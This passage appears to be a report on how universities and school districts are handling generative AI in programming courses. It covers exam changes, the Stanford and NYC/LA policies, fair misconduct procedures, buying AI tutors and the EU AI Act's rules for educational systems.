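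The 20% figure covers every subject, so it is a poor guide to introductory programming courses. Teachers may not mind AI doing work outside what they teach, such as writing code for a statistical exercise in sociology or correcting the spelling in a CS1 report. Computing courses look more cautious. *Analysis of Generative AI Policies in Computing Course Syllabi* (Ali, Collier and colleagues, 2024) found mostly restrictive rules in US courses. *A Comparative Analysis of Institutional and Course Generative AI Policies* (Ganguly, Johri and colleagues, 2026) found that computing instructors at US research universities remain more cautious than their institutions.

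Some computing instructors have gone from forbidding AI to grading how students use it. *Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes instructors who now count students' prompts and chat records towards the mark. The study interviewed only six instructors, which is too few to show a trend. The approach also needs testing, because students can produce a thoughtful-looking record after they have done the work.

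Exams have become stricter. Nine of the 13 US instructors whom Gu and colleagues interviewed had moved to pen and paper in some form, and one course fails anyone who scores below 50% on its exams combined, whatever their homework marks. Gu and colleagues object that such policies protect grades without helping students learn. An instructor in their study said students need several chances to practise on paper before a paper exam, but she hadn't had time to redesign the course to provide them.

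The objection is fair when a course changes only its exam, but weaker when the exam comes early enough to change the rest of the course. Halfway through the term, an instructor in the study by Lau and colleagues asked his class of 450 to write a short Python function from scratch, and a third scored zero. He had planned to introduce GitHub Copilot afterwards but dropped the idea.

Most teachers have changed their rules on AI more than their courses. Sam Lau writes for O'Reilly that his team was surprised to find so few instructors who had redesigned their assignments or teaching. In their survey of 169 computing instructors, 80% thought it important to build AI into the curriculum and 37% often used it in class. Respondents chose to take part, so both figures may be too high. The most common obstacle in the survey by Gordon and colleagues was a lack of examples of good practice, which 48%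 reported. Only 10% said institutional or departmental policy held them back.

### Stanford in October 2026

Stanford's latest course changes began with decisions by individual programmes outside computer science. Weiner (2026), in *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies*, reports that the university's compulsory civics programme has brought back paper assignments, added reading quizzes and recommended that instructors keep screens out of class. Some lecturers in the writing programme have added in-class writing and notes on paper. None of these changes sets a rule for Stanford's programming courses.

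Jay Hamilton, the vice provost for undergraduate education, said that students proposed the weekly low-stakes quizzes when the university asked how to reduce AI use, because they wanted a way to show they had done the work. He also said that problem set scores have risen while final exam scores have dipped, a pattern that many programming teachers also describe.

A few days later, Stanford's faculty senate discussed what should happen to students who break AI rules. A student there who gets no credit for a course because of a violation can retake it for full credit, and the transcript then shows a repeated course but not the violation. Schmidt (2026) reports in *Faculty Senate reviews AI disciplinary policy* that only three universities have such a rule. Larry Marshall, the interim head of the disciplinary office, told the senate that a violation should not define a student's time at Stanford,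 but warned that violations will continue if the university signals that they are no big deal. He asked the senate to study the rule but proposed no immediate change, and the senate made none.

Students have less reason to deny a violation when the penalty is lenient enough to recover from, and a confession settles a case far more reliably than detection software can.

### A fair process

Instructors can rarely prove misconduct in a ten-line function, and AI detectors are too unreliable to use as proof. Of the 27 Canadian institutions, ten discourage or do not support detectors, three permit them with caution and 14 don't mention them. In 2025, the University of Waterloo stopped using the detector built into Turnitin, a plagiarism checker.

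The university should settle its procedure for suspected violations before the first case. At a minimum, the student should see the reasons for suspicion, the rule as it stood when she did the assignment, and all the evidence, including any record of her editing. She needs time to answer and to bring evidence of her own, such as earlier programs. Someone other than her teacher should decide the case, and a third person should hear any appeal. The university also has to state how sure the decision-maker must be, because "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing" can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

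A slow procedure can also be unfair. One instructor told Gu and colleagues that she could report only a quarter of her suspected cases because each required stepping through a recording of the student's work, which could last hours. Whether a student was charged therefore depended partly on when the instructor ran out of time. Another instructor avoids hearings, as the course that used Provena does, by deducting marks for any function not taught in class. Half the students lost marks on the first homework, possibly including some who had learned the functions on their own.

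### Two school districts, two bans

American school districts have tried banning ChatGPT before. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a looser policy by August.

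The restrictions of September 2026 are broader, and they differ in whom they cover:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Through eighth grade (about age 14), nearly 600,000 | All students |
| High school | Limited use, for topics such as AI literacy and career readiness | Blocked as well |
| How long | One year | The 2026–27 school year, while the district writes guidelines |

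New York's ban covers AI tutors as well as chatbots, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*, so a tutor built to withhold answers is treated the same as ChatGPT. Teachers may use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel students in crisis. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that the city still allows assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English. The plan also makes exceptions for coding assignments and robotics, but these seem to concern its new limits on screen time, so they probably don't let students below ninth grade use a chatbot for help with programming. Days before term, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that the city had still not made clear which products the ban affected.

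The Los Angeles school district now blocks all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets it gives students. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised parents and the school board. *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026) describes it as a restriction for one school year. A 17-year-old in a programming class there can't use AI on a school laptop, while a student in New York might be allowed to, though both can use it on their own phones.

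A district can defend a pause for young children more easily than a university could defend one for adults, because it is responsible for 600,000 children of very different ages and there is little evidence on what AI does to their learning. But neither district has announced a plan to measure the pause's effects, so they may know little more in a year than they do today. As a result of such pauses, first-year university students will arrive with very different experience of AI depending on their district, and a CS1 teacher can't assume that they know how to use it or what counts as cheating.

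### What to settle before buying

A university that wants to give every student the same tool can buy a licence. In 2025, California State University signed an 18-month contract with OpenAI for about $17 million, which gave more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff access to ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities. That comes to

$17,000,000 / 523,000 ≈ $32.50 per person

or about $1.80 a month, compared with $20 for an individual subscription. The university pays for people who never log in, so the cost per actual user is higher. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on conversations in this version.

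A university licence for a general chatbot reduces inequality between students who can and can't pay for one, but it doesn't provide a course tutor. A university can therefore pay for a tool that its own CS1 course forbids, and students will reasonably ask whether to follow the university or the course.

**Student data.** Students often put their name and student number in a comment at the top of a program, so sending it to an AI tool can reveal who wrote it. The Canadian institutions disagree about when staff may put student work into an AI tool. Kwantlen Polytechnic University requires explicit consent. Sheridan College bars tools that sell student data or train on it. The Southern Alberta Institute of Technology treats enrolment as agreement that staff may submit students' written work to an approved tool for feedback, so a student can refuse only by studying elsewhere.

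Universities need to decide separately whether to allow coding assistants, because these may send an outside company the surrounding files as well as the line the student is typing. Ho and colleagues recommend that universities state whether their list of approved tools covers them. The university's contract with the company should also specify how long the company keeps conversations and who at the university may read them. Students will ask their honest questions elsewhere if teachers can search a tutor's logs for evidence of cheating.

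A course that depends on an outside company's AI tutor is at risk if the company fails or changes the model. In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, an AI platform made for its students, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The start-up that built it had furloughed most of its staff within about three months of the launch. A university can limit the damage by keeping its exercises, prompts and test questions in a form that works with another company's model, and by making sure that students can finish the course if the tutor becomes unavailable partway through. It also needs notice of model changes, which can alter how a tutor behaves. The CS50 Duck, for example, began to reveal more code after a change of model.

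Before signing a contract for an AI tutor, a university should have disabled students try it on a real exercise. A blind student needs a screen reader to announce each new reply and to read code with its indentation, since a mistake in Python code can be in the indentation. A student who can't use a mouse needs to reach the chat from the editor by keyboard. A course that requires the tutor also needs to offer an equivalent to students who can't use it or who refuse its terms on data.

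**Evidence.** Satisfaction surveys and higher homework marks are the easiest results for a supplier to show, but a buyer should ask for results on an unassisted test, from students like its own, against a fair alternative. Where these don't exist, the university can run a trial before it buys for everyone. Suppose it gives the tutor to a random half of a 600-student course and compares exam scores. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), the smallest effect it could reliably find is

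(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

A single course could miss a benefit as small as the 0.15 found in the Taipei trial, but two or three universities using the same exam questions could detect it by combining their results. In July 2026, New York rightly told principals to pause software purchases until its policy was ready, though buyers need more than a policy.

### The EU AI Act

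In the European Union, the law will soon add duties of its own. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. In education, that class covers systems intended for four purposes:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can have access to
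- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An LLM that grades programs or conducts an oral exam falls under the second purpose, and software that watches students through a webcam during an exam falls under the fourth. An ordinary autograder only runs fixed test cases, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act. A detector that staff run on homework is harder to classify, because the fourth purpose mentions tests and a weekly assignment may not be one.

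Whether a tutor counts as high-risk depends on how it uses what it learns about the student. A chatbot that answers a question about a loop and records no judgement of the student is unlikely to be high-risk. The software in the Taipei trial estimated each student's level and chose her next problem accordingly, which looks very much like evaluating learning in order to steer it. Iris falls between the two because it uses test results to decide how much help to give. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't significantly influence decisions, unless they profile individuals. Adding a dashboard that ranks students by ability could therefore change a tutor's legal status even if its answers to students stayed the same.

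The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The university that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell students when the system helps make decisions about them. A university that builds its own grader may have to meet both sets of duties.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for educational uses. The delay does not affect data protection law, which already applies to student records. It also does not affect the Act's ban on software that infers students' emotions, which has been in force since February 2025 with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A university that signs a three-year contract now should specify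 in it who will do the extra work when the duties begin.
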